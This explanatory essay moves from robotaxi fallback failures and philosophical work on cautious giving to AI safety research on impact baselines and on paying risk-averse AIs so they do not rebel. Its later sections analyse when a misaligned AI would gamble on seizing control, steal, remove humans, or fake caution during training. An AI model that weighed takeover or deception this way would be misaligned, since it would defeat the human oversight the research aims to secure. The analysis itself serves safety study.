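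The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, lists avoidance as a legitimate way to treat a risk, which means deciding not to start or continue the activity that causes it. If a factory uses a toxic solvent to clean parts that don't need cleaning, it can stop without finding a replacement. But the standard also warns that treatments can introduce new risks that have to be managed. If the parts do need cleaning and the factory switches to a flammable solvent, its workers are less likely to be poisoned but more likely to be hurt in a fire.

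### A robotaxi that stopped and then moved

A machine can make the same kind of mistake within seconds. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the vehicle's data. According to their January 2024 report, the car was travelling at 19.1 miles per hour, braked just before the collision and hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour (30 kilometres per hour). It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had given nearly the same distance and speed when it suspended Cruise's driverless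 permits three weeks after the collision.

Pulling over was a safety measure. An automated car with nobody at the wheel needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International, a standards body for the car industry, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the circumstances, the car may stop in its lane or leave traffic first. After a minor collision, leaving traffic usually makes sense because another vehicle could hit a car standing in the road.

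Exponent found that Cruise's software had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to side impacts by moving out of traffic. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

Some invented numbers show how much the safety of pulling over depends on the situation. Suppose a car that stays in its lane after a collision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second crash that seriously injures someone, and pulling over reduces that to 1 in 10,000. But if someone is under the car, moving it will almost certainly injure them further. Pulling over is therefore safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 1,100. After a known collision with a pedestrian, the chance is much higher than that, so the car should stay where it is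 until someone has checked underneath.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped in such cases. It told the US road safety regulator that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fallback can therefore work well in almost every test and still be wrong in a rare situation that its designers failed to distinguish from common ones.

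### When the stopped car is the hazard

Stopping isn't always the right response either. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and to many traffic lights. Robotaxis operated by Waymo, another driverless car company, stopped at junctions where the lights were out and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

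Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but some had sent requests for staff to confirm it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff replied late, and the cars waited in the road.

Requesting confirmation is a cautious choice for a single car, but a power cut can make many cars do it at once. Suppose 20 staff members each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. Two simultaneous requests would both be answered within 30 seconds, but if there were 400, the last car would wait ten minutes. A test with one car, or with breakdowns that happen independently, wouldn't reveal this problem.

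A stopped robotaxi also puts different people at risk. Its passenger is fairly safe, but it may hold up an ambulance with a patient on board. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queues, but a car that crosses without waiting for staff to confirm could hit someone they would have noticed.

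## A donor who compares acting with doing nothing

Cruise's car would have done less harm by staying still, while Waymo's cars held up traffic by waiting. We can judge such choices by the outcome on the street or by the difference the car makes to it. Philosophers draw the same distinction for charitable giving. A cautious donor may be averse to risk in how the world turns out or in how much difference she makes, and the two attitudes can lead to opposite choices.

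### A flood barrier judged in two ways

Suppose a town will be worth 0 next year if its river floods and 100 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A donor can pay for a barrier that would save 10 in a flood but cost the town 2 in upkeep in a dry year.

| | Flood | No flood | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town's value if she does nothing | 0 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Town's value if she builds | 10 | 98 | 54 | 1,936 |
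| Difference made by doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference made by building | +10 | −2 | 4 | 36 |

The difference the donor makes is the town's value given what she does, minus its value if she does nothing. Doing nothing therefore makes a difference of 0 with no variance, even if a flood were certain.

Suppose she scores each option by its mean minus 0.2 times its variance. If she applies this to the difference she makes, building scores 4 − 7.2 = −3.2 and doing nothing scores 0, so she leaves the town unprotected. If she applies it to the town's value, building scores −333 and doing nothing scores −450, so she builds. A donor who looked only at the worst case would face the same conflict, so squaring doesn't cause it. Building raises the town's worst outcome from 0 to 10 but lowers the worst difference she could make from 0 to −2.

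The variances are linked by the formula

variance with barrier = variance without + variance of the difference + 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is negative if the barrier helps most when the town is worst off. Here it is −300, so the sum is 2,500 + 36 − 600 = 1,936. The barrier works like insurance. If the +10 and −2 came at random, whatever the river did, the covariance would be zero and the variance would rise to 2,536. Building would then be riskier on both reckonings, though the standard deviation of the town's value would rise only from 50 to 50.4.

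### Reasons to dislike variance

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ask what a risk-averse person has against variance. They compare three bets with a mean of 4.5:

- a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1
- a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001
- a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5.5 million, with a loss of 1 otherwise

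Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes will mainly object to the second bet. Someone who disregards very small probabilities will treat the third as a certain loss of 1. An ambiguity-averse person, who dislikes not knowing the odds, has no special objection to any of the bets because all the odds are given.

A donor can apply each of these attitudes to the world or to the difference she makes. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that reducing the risk of human extinction does the most good on average, but the chance that her money prevents extinction may be one in a trillion trillion. A global health charity would be much more likely to do good, but only a modest amount. If Evie disregards tiny probabilities of making a difference, she will choose global health. But the chance of extinction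 itself may be much larger, so a donor who disregarded only unlikely states of the world would still have to take it into account.

Mustafa, another of their donors, is choosing between two health charities and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving everything to the slightly better one leaves a 50% chance that his money achieves nothing, while splitting it might reduce that to 25%. Diversifying protects an investor's whole fortune, but Mustafa's $1,000 is a tiny part of what the world spends on health, so splitting it does almost nothing except lower the chance that he personally does no good.

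### Is it benevolent to play safe with one's own difference?

Greaves and colleagues define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. They argue that aversion to risk about one's own difference is incompatible with this. In one of their examples, a coin toss determines how good the world will be. With one of their amounts filled in, the options are:

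| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Both A and B guarantee at least 10 and offer a 50% chance of at least 20, but only B offers any chance of 25. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning its chance of reaching any given level is never lower than A's and is sometimes higher. A does better on heads, but that doesn't matter because stochastic dominance compares the overall probabilities of reaching each level, not the results for each side of the coin.

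A makes a difference of 10 for certain, and B makes a difference of 0 or 25. A donor who values a difference at its square root scores A at 3.16 and B at 2.5, and so chooses the dominated option. She would keep choosing A until B's payoff on tails reached 40. (A footnote in the paper implies 22.5, but the square roots give 40.)

The other argument involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does harm equivalent to, say, half a life, or a risky project that is equally likely to save four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both choose them, exactly one succeeds.

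With the square-root rule, the safe project scores √1.5 = 1.22 and the risky one scores 0.5 × √4 = 1, so each person chooses the safe project. Together they achieve 3. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have achieved 4 for certain, so the people they wanted to help would have faced no risk.

Ambiguity aversion can cause the same failure. In another example, two people bet on urns of red and black balls, one on red and the other on black. A winning bet saves 10 lives if the urn's proportions are known, and slightly more if they are unknown. If both people use the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so the larger number of lives is certain to be saved. Yet each may choose the known urn to avoid ambiguity about what she personally achieves.

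Rio and Renzo could avoid their mistake by caring about the difference they make together, but it is hard to say why the group should include only them. Greaves and colleagues suspect that widening the group leads back to ordinary benevolence, because the difference everyone makes together is close to how the world turns out.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that many donors want to play safe because they want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who pays for malaria nets can expect to do something significant, while one who funds work against extinction will almost certainly change nothing. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this justifies the preference. If a life gains meaning through benevolence, it would be odd for a less benevolent choice to give it more meaning.

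That reply works only for people who get their meaning from benevolence. A doctor may want to look back on patients she cured, even if she could have saved more lives in expectation by joining a research project that would probably fail. Such a wish needn't be vain. Outsiders may also object if a charity's director spends the whole budget on a project that has a 99% chance of achieving nothing, even though the meaning of their own lives doesn't depend on it. Greaves and colleagues accept that considerations other than benevolence may matter morally, but conclude that donors shouldn't mistake such preferences for benevolence.

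### Not knowing how good the rest of the world is

A more practical defence is that a donor can estimate what $1,000 worth of malaria nets will do but has no idea how much value the whole world will contain, so it may seem sensible to manage only the risk she can estimate. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives a reason to consider the rest of the world too, by showing that uncertainty about it can make one option more likely than another to reach any given level of total value.

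The basic gamble saves two lives or causes one death, with equal probability. It is more likely than doing nothing to save two lives, but also more likely to cause a death, so neither option stochastically dominates the other.

The total value in the world is the gamble's payoff plus the value of everything else, which the gamble doesn't affect and which is independent of whether the gamble succeeds. For any level L, the gamble lifts the total from below L to at least L if it succeeds and the value of everything else is up to 2 below L. It pulls the total below L if it fails and the value of everything else is at least L but less than 1 above it. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching L whenever the value of everything else is more likely to be within 2 below L than within 1 above it.

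If the donor is very uncertain about the rest of the world, the wider range contains roughly twice as much probability. This is then true for every L, so the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing. The gamble dominates whenever the probability density (probability per unit of value) never changes by more than a factor of 2 within any 3 units.

To get exact figures, Tarsney assumes that the donor is 95% confident that the value of everything else lies within 500 lives of its average. He considers this range implausibly narrow. He uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. Each gamble below has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving lives:

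| Lives saved if it succeeds | Better on average if p is above | Stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

For the small gamble, the expected-value and dominance thresholds are almost the same. A donor who refuses it at p = 30% because she might do harm is choosing a lower chance of reaching any given level of total value. For the large gamble, the dominance threshold is twelve times the expected-value threshold. So the argument doesn't require Evie to bet on one chance in a trillion trillion, and Tarsney counts this as an advantage of judging options by stochastic dominance alone.

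The same test applies to the barrier if its outcomes of +10 and −2 are independent of everything else. If the donor's uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution, building dominates doing nothing even when the donor is 95% confident of that value to within about 9 units.

The result depends on the tails of the distribution of the rest of the world's value. If that value were normally distributed, the density far below the average would rise so steeply that the narrower range above L would contain more probability than the wider range below it. The gamble would then fail to dominate however large the standard deviation, but with a large one it would fail only at levels the world's value is extremely unlikely to be near. The result also depends on the independence assumption, because a risky project that tended to fail in the worst futures could make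 those futures worse.

The conclusion is also odd. One option dominates only because the donor doesn't know the exact value of the rest of the world. If she learned it, neither option would dominate, whatever that value turned out to be. Tarsney grants that this seems implausible at first, but defends it. The argument doesn't apply to a donor who gives no weight to the total value of the world, but such a donor can't appeal to benevolence as Greaves and colleagues define it.

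### Harm done and harm allowed

Many people believe that it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. In the barrier example, the 2 lost in a dry year is harm the donor causes, and the 10 lost in a flood is harm she allows if she doesn't build. If harm she causes counts k times as much, building is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2k = 5 − k

on average, so she should decline when k is above 5.

This is a coherent reason to decline, but it differs from aversion to variance. Suppose another project adds 13 with probability 4/13 and otherwise does nothing. The difference it makes has a mean of 4 and a variance of 36, as with the barrier, but it harms nobody. A donor who penalises variance in the difference she makes must treat the two projects alike, while one who objects to causing harm will reject the barrier and fund the other project.

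Who bears the harm also matters. If the townspeople would gladly accept a loss of 2 in dry years for protection worth 10 in floods, the donor isn't imposing a harm on them. Her objection is much stronger if the barrier diverts water onto a village downstream.

Bernard Williams's 1973 example involves a larger harm. Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, who will otherwise die with them. Greaves and colleagues report that most philosophers think Jim should shoot, but that non-consequentialists see a strong moral reason against it, which conflicts with benevolence. They think cautious donors can less easily use this defence, because such donors usually intend their choices to express benevolence. The risk for Mustafa and Evie is that a donation achieves nothing, so they aren't avoiding harm.

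A strict rule against causing harm is difficult to apply when the harm is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of how someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person should judge an act with a minuscule chance of killing one. Forbidding every such act would rule out driving to work. Allowing acts whose risk is below some limit avoids this, but several permitted acts can together exceed the limit. If the limit is 1%, three acts that each have a 0.5% chance of killing someone are all permitted, although together they have about a 1.5% chance.

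### One barrier or a hundred

Looking at a whole policy can also make caution less attractive. A single barrier does harm half the time. But suppose the donor can build barriers in 100 towns on separate rivers, each with the same payoffs as before. The total difference she makes then has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 60, and the chance that it is negative is below one in a billion.

| | CVaR at 10% of her difference | Mean − 0.2 × variance |
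|---|---|---|
| One barrier | −2 | −3.2 |
| 100 barriers on separate rivers | about +295 | −320 |
| 100 barriers on one river | −200 | −71,600 |

A donor who uses CVaR refuses each barrier on its own but accepts the policy of building them all. If she decides town by town, she turns down a nearly certain gain of hundreds. A donor who penalises variance refuses both the single barriers and the policy. The mean and the variance both grow a hundredfold under the policy, so her score, already negative for one barrier, becomes more negative.

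In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao builds a general argument on this kind of comparison. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people, when they consider each decision as part of a larger series, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. To the extent that the series should guide each choice, he concludes, they should ignore risk in single choices too.

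How much this helps depends on the series. If all 100 towns lie on one river, the difference the donor makes is +1,000 or −200 with equal chance, and under CVaR she should refuse the policy, just as she should refuse the single barrier. Someone leaving one large bequest has no series of her own to average over. She could count other people's bequests as part of the series, as Rio and Renzo could have counted each other's projects, but then she no longer cares only about the difference she makes herself.

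### When the barrier already exists

So far, doing nothing has meant not building. Now suppose the barrier already stands, and the donor has set up a payment for its upkeep that continues until she cancels it. If she does nothing, the town is worth 10 in a flood and 98 in a dry year. Cancelling changes that by −10 in a flood and +2 in a dry year, with a mean of −4 and a variance of 36. With the same penalty as before, cancelling scores −11.2, so she keeps the barrier.

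She therefore keeps an existing barrier that she would have refused to build, although in both cases she is choosing between a town worth 0 or 100 and one worth 10 or 98. The cases differ only in which option counts as doing nothing. If she had to renew the payment every year, renewing would count as acting, and she would let the barrier decay.

Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the idea of doing nothing is coherent, but note that if it isn't, preferences that rely on it have no basis. Comparing the options directly with each other wouldn't solve the problem for risk aversion about the difference one makes, because the resulting preferences could be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

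### Baselines for machines

AI safety researchers faced the same problem when they tried to stop machines from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room might break a vase because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for how far the robot moves the world from a baseline. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, compares three baselines in small grid worlds.

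The simplest baseline is *the starting state*. It fails when the world changes for good reasons. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a person who was about to eat it. Eating the sushi would change the world from its starting state, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt.

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had *never acted* removes that motive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to that baseline.

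The researchers avoided both mistakes by comparing each action with *not acting from now on*. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This baseline fails when the agent has already started something that will cause harm unless it acts again. Suppose a robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will blow a vase over unless someone shuts it. The robot may be penalized for opening the door, but after that the baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by going back to shut the door. The problem is more dangerous in a moving car. If doing nothing means holding the wheel still, the baseline on a bend is a crash, so steering safely counts as a large effect.

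*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) also compared each action with doing nothing, but penalised changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Later in 2020, Turner and other colleagues applied the method to SafeLife, a larger and more complicated grid game, and found that it avoided many side effects with a modest loss in task performance. All these experiments still used simple simulations.

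Later work has treated the baseline as a design decision for each system. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the field and lists the choice of baseline alongside how to measure the distance from it and how heavily to penalise that distance. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extended version of Turner's penalty as one layer in a strict order of priorities. Letting humans direct the agent and switch it off ranks above having little impact, which ranks above doing the task.

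A designer cannot use any baseline to determine which changes are welcome. An agent that stops a toddler from swallowing a battery interferes with the ordinary course of events in the same way as one that stops a person from eating sushi, but only the second is a nuisance. For a vehicle on the road, the car industry's minimal risk condition is more useful than literal inaction because engineers choose it for being safe. It also has to vary with the situation, as Cruise's car showed.

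## An AI that chooses between a sure payment and a gamble for control

Unlike a car, which uses a fallback its engineers chose, a *misaligned* AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, would choose its own. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to dislike risk, so that a misaligned one would rather take a modest payment than gamble on seizing control. An older worry is that wanting certainty could have the opposite effect, because an agent may seek control to be sure of reaching its goal.

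### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying such an AI and letting it spend the money as it likes, with some vetting. It would then lose its pay if it rebelled and failed.

A risk-neutral AI would accept only an enormous payment. If it thinks it has an even chance of taking over, rebelling is worth half of everything on average, so the developers would have to offer more than half, even if the AI trusted them completely.

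The proposal is therefore to train AIs to value extra resources less and less. The suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future pay. This is the exponential utility used earlier to compare the lottery ticket with its mirror image, plus 1. Economists call it constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the bets that an agent accepts don't depend on how rich it already is. With a = 0.01:

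| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Even chance of $100 or nothing | 0.316 |
| $40 for certain | 0.330 |
| $500 for certain | 0.993 |
| Control of everything for certain | about 1 |

Utility never exceeds 1, so control of everything is worth only 0.007 more than $500. Suppose the AI expects to receive $500 with probability q if it cooperates, or to gain control with probability p if it rebels, and to get nothing otherwise. It then cooperates when 0.993q is greater than p.

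For other payments, the smallest sufficient offer is

(1/a) × ln(q / (q − p)).

| Chance of payment (q) | Chance of takeover (p) | Offer to the risk-averse AI | Offer to a risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $70 | 51% of everything |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | 56% of everything |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | 98% of everything |
| 50% | 60% | no offer works | no offer works |

The third row is the report's main example, with the price rounded up to $394. For an AI that discounts future money by 10% a year, that equals a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens to thousands of times the minimum, partly in case they have misjudged the AI's attitudes and partly because AIs may deserve to be paid.

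The exact value of *a* matters little for preventing takeover. If *a* is 10,000 times smaller, the AI is almost risk neutral about bets of $1,000, and the offer in the third row rises to about $3.9 million. That could still be worth paying for the labour of a very capable AI.

### Money rather than training reward

Most of the methods described so far make an agent averse to risk in its return. Forethought distinguishes this from aversion to risk in resources such as money and computing time. An AI could learn to avoid policies with variable scores and still gamble for control, because it may want things that it can buy with resources but not with a training score.

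Thornley and MacAskill reject giving AIs points instead of money for a similar reason. An AI might be cautious about points but risk neutral about paperclips. Money is different because it helps with almost any goal. If every dollar buys one paperclip, a rational and well-informed AI that cares only about the average number of paperclips will be risk neutral about dollars. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training it to be cautious about dollars would therefore change how it values paperclips.

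Diminishing utility also differs from a dislike of variance. Unlike a CARA agent, an agent that penalises variance may turn down a gamble whose worst outcome beats the sure alternative, as with the free lottery ticket.

The two kinds of risk attitude can coexist. One of the report's training methods, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, leaves the usual reward alone and pays the AI according to how much reward it earns. Suppose an AI starts with no money, its total return is always below 10, and its total pay is

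−100 × ln(1 − 0.1 × return).

A return of 1 then pays $10.50, a return of 5 pays $69.30, and a return of 9 pays $230.30. Ordinary training treats a certain return of 5 as equal to an even chance of 1 or 9, so it treats a sure $69.30 as equal to a gamble that pays about $120 on average. The AI is risk neutral about return and, if it learns to care about the money, risk averse about dollars.

An AI learns nothing about risk from this method when a task has only two possible returns, such as pass or fail, because every AI that wants more money will then maximise its chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill point out that most pass-or-fail training already allows more than two returns, because developers adjust the reward for things like the length of an answer. For tasks that do have only two, they suggest letting the AI bet on its own success.

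### When cooperating isn't the safe option

The proposal works only if q is greater than p, and q depends both on whether the developers will pay and on whether the AI will be able to use the money. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the developers will keep their promise and, if they do, a 60% chance that it will still be running and free to spend the money. Then q is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over would rebel however much it was offered, because cooperating would be the riskier choice.

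A small wage is also less effective if the AI expects to be replaced soon. Ten cents a day is worth about $394 if it continues indefinitely, but only about $35, which has a utility of 0.30, if the AI expects its developers to replace it after a year. The AI would then rebel if its chance of success were above about 30%, even if it were sure of being paid until then. Raising the wage to $10 a day solves this problem cheaply, but no wage can make up for a low q.

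Risk aversion can also encourage theft, because a risk-averse AI may prefer a small gain it is confident of getting to a larger one that depends on someone else's promise. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51% chance of being paid $394 with a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. Their example AI cooperates, but a more risk-averse AI, with a above about 0.07, would steal. The example AI would also steal if the same 99% chance were for $71.

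The paper proposes several ways to raise q. Developers could pay their AIs and build a record of doing so, adopt policies about honesty towards AIs, or set up a charitable trust that is legally bound to fulfil reasonable requests. The paper also acknowledges obstacles. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so the AI has reason to doubt the evidence they give it, and other people will probably make fake offers. An AI may also doubt that anyone will honour a promise after society has changed radically.

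They concede that an extremely powerful AI might be so sure a rebellion would succeed that no promise of payment could be more credible. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first and use those AIs' work to align the stronger ones. Weaker AIs may also suspect that an apparent chance to rebel is a test, which lowers p.

### Early warnings and useful work

An AI that waits until it is almost sure to succeed gives people no failed attempt to learn from. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected there that the proposal would remove such "warning shots". The reply was that an AI could show convincing evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would have a similar effect without the damage.

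Other critics doubt that the effect would be similar, because people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from a laboratory. Thornley answers that waiting for takeover attempts means accepting some chance that one succeeds. He suggests giving the AI $100, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, and seeing whether it spends the money on something else. This demonstration would be simpler, and anyone with access to the AI could repeat it.

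This demonstration would be vivid only if the AI believed it could disobey without being punished. An AI that suspected a trap would make the donation. One critic also worries that training might make AIs too cautious to accept any deal, so developers would get neither a warning nor a confession.

A second group of objections concerns useful work that requires taking risks, such as running a company or negotiating a treaty. A very cautious AI might be bad at this work. One reply is that the AI only has to be cautious about its own resources. Similarly, most hedge fund traders are risk averse about their own wealth, and their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money.

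That answer is weaker if the AI also cares about what happens in the world. Suppose it fears a catastrophe and can use its pay to soften one. Following an instruction earns the pay but makes the catastrophe more likely. If the AI expects to be able to use the money in a fraction s of catastrophes, Thornley and MacAskill's calculation implies that it will tolerate an increase in risk by a factor of about

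1 / (1 − s).

With s at 50%, the AI will accept a doubling of the risk, and with s at 90%, a tenfold increase. An instruction that raises the risk from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies it by 1,000, so the AI would refuse unless s was above 99.9%, even if people thought the benefits easily justified the risk. The paper therefore advises against combining CARA with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, and suggests that it fits better with AIs that aim to follow instructions within limits.

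Critics also argue that payment buys only work that looks good. A misaligned AI asked for a plan to align a more powerful AI could hand over one that looks convincing but fails. Thornley proposes a regular wage for following instructions, plus a bonus once people can judge the results. With the 51% and 50% chances used earlier, a bonus paid after five years would have to be about $633. Providing the money is easier than meeting the other requirement, which is that the AI believes its developers will survive, recognise good work and still keep their promise five years later.

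### From small bets to enormous ones

Developers can train an AI on bets of a few hundred dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. The proposal therefore depends on whether caution learned from small bets carries over to enormous ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Kristina Zhang, Thornley and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. They trained it to make cautious choices at low stakes, then tested it at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time. Afterwards, it did so about 67% of the time with the best training method and 46% with the worst of the three main ones. The researchers found similar effects in four other small models, and no significant drop in scores on a standard test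 of general knowledge.

This is a large change, but the model still chose the gamble about a third of the time, and these were written questions rather than real opportunities. The caution also partly spread to other goods, including lives saved and money for a user. That helps if developers want general caution, but it is a problem for the hedge fund answer, which requires an AI to be cautious with its own money and risk-neutral with its client's.

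An AI that already had hidden goals might also fake caution during training. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is simple and may take hold before an AI has the means or motive to deceive anyone. They cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who needed only 32 examples to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. The experiment doesn't test whether the habit is lost as easily as it is learned, which it might be. Thornley and MacAskill claim only that the method is likely enough to work to be worth pursuing.

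### The agent that keeps checking

Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the opposite worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI gains nothing from making more than that, so the goal seems safer than making as many as possible. But the AI can never be completely sure that it has finished, because it might have miscounted or its memories might be false.

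Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After one count it is 99% sure, so its expected utility is 0.99. If a second count would raise its confidence to 99.9%, counting again is worth 0.009, and a third count might be worth 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero. The AI therefore keeps checking, and acquires more resources to check with, unless something else it could do is worth more.

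*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers asking the AI to reach its goal only with some probability below 1. But the AI might then never be certain that it had reached the required probability. A programmer could avoid this with a rule that switches the AI off once its own estimate of that probability passes 99%. This works only if the AI has no reason to interfere with the rule.

Diminishing utility does not by itself prevent such endless checking, although a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that it would. Bostrom's AI already gets no benefit from extra paperclips and still keeps checking. It would stop only if checking meant giving up something it values more than the extra certainty.

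CARA can make certainty very valuable. With a = 0.01, an AI that has $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing it all would pay up to about $540 to remove that chance, while a risk-neutral owner would pay at most $10. Once the AI has several hundred dollars, more money adds almost nothing to its utility, so the main way left to raise its expected utility is to make losing its money less likely. Buying insurance is harmless, but the AI could also protect its money by weakening the people who might take it away.

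### An agent that ignores variance

People are a large source of unpredictability, so a variance-averse agent has a reason to control or remove them. Suppose an AI has 2,000 paperclips and loses a point for every paperclip above or below 2,000. If people are equally likely to add 10 paperclips or take 10 away, the AI's expected loss is 10 points with people present and zero without them.

One proposed remedy is a "variance-indifferent" agent. It estimates the average number of paperclips each action will produce and picks the action whose average is closest to the target. If the target is 2,000, it is indifferent between a certain 2,000 and an even chance of 1,000 or 3,000. The ordinary agent would lose nothing with the first option and 1,000 points with the second.

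The proposal's author tried both agents in a tiny simulation. Each started with 100 paperclips and a target of 100, and had three steps in which it could make a paperclip, create a human, remove one or do nothing. The humans made and destroyed paperclips at random. The ordinary agent learned to remove every human under all the training settings tested. The results for the variance-indifferent agent were mixed:

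| Humans at the end, compared with the start | Share of variance-indifferent agents |
|---|---|
| Fewer | 49% |
| The same number | 13% |
| More | 38% |

According to the author, the agent had to learn its averages from limited data. Removing a human led to predictable results, so the agent's estimate of the average was usually close to 100. Creating a human led to noisier results, so luck tended to push the estimate above or below 100. Although the agent ignored variance due to chance, that randomness still affected its choices by making its estimates unreliable.

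The idea would have failed even with better estimates. Readers pointed out that people also change the average. If people destroy five more paperclips than they make, the agent expects 95 paperclips with them and 100 without, so it still has a reason to remove them. Even when people don't affect the average, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep them. The response was largely negative, and the author stopped working on the proposal.

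### Would a paid AI take control to reduce variance?

Thornley and MacAskill consider this worry about their own proposal. If a paperclip-making AI cooperates, humans keep control of the future, and small events can change which people are born and what they do. The number of paperclips in the world therefore remains highly uncertain. Taking control would remove much of that uncertainty.

They find that the effect on the price is tiny. Under CARA, the AI wants the average of exp(−aw) to be as low as possible, with w now counting paperclips. Independent noise multiplies this average by some factor M. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 paperclips, M is about 90. With a 51% chance of payment x and a 50% chance of takeover, the averages are:

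- *Cooperate:* M × (0.49 + 0.51 × exp(−ax))
- *Rebel:* M × 0.5, plus almost nothing if the rebellion succeeds

Noise makes cooperating and a failed rebellion worse by the same factor, M, so it has almost no effect on the AI's choice between cooperating and rebelling. In the report's example, where a successful rebellion produces only 1,000 paperclips, the AI must be paid enough to make 392.95 paperclips before it will cooperate without noise, and at most 393.18 with noise.

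The result depends on the noise being equally large after cooperation and after a failed rebellion. Like everything else in the proposal, it also depends on q being greater than p. If p is greater, noise strengthens the AI's preference for rebelling.

The same reasoning applies to preventing a catastrophe. In another of the report's examples, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling halves the chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, made up of a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe in which the AI has been paid and can soften the harm, and a 9.8% chance of one in which it can do nothing. The AI narrowly prefers to cooperate, because it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. If money were useless in a catastrophe, the AI would rebel to cut the chance from 20% to 10%.

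### Whose attitude to risk?

An AI agent that acts for someone else also needs an attitude to risk in that person's affairs. In an OpenAI-funded report for Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that this attitude affects users' trust and everyone else's safety. Most people are at least moderately risk averse, but how averse they are varies considerably. An AI that is reckless, whether because it is poorly designed or because it copies a reckless user, could threaten other people and do harm for which nobody can be held accountable.

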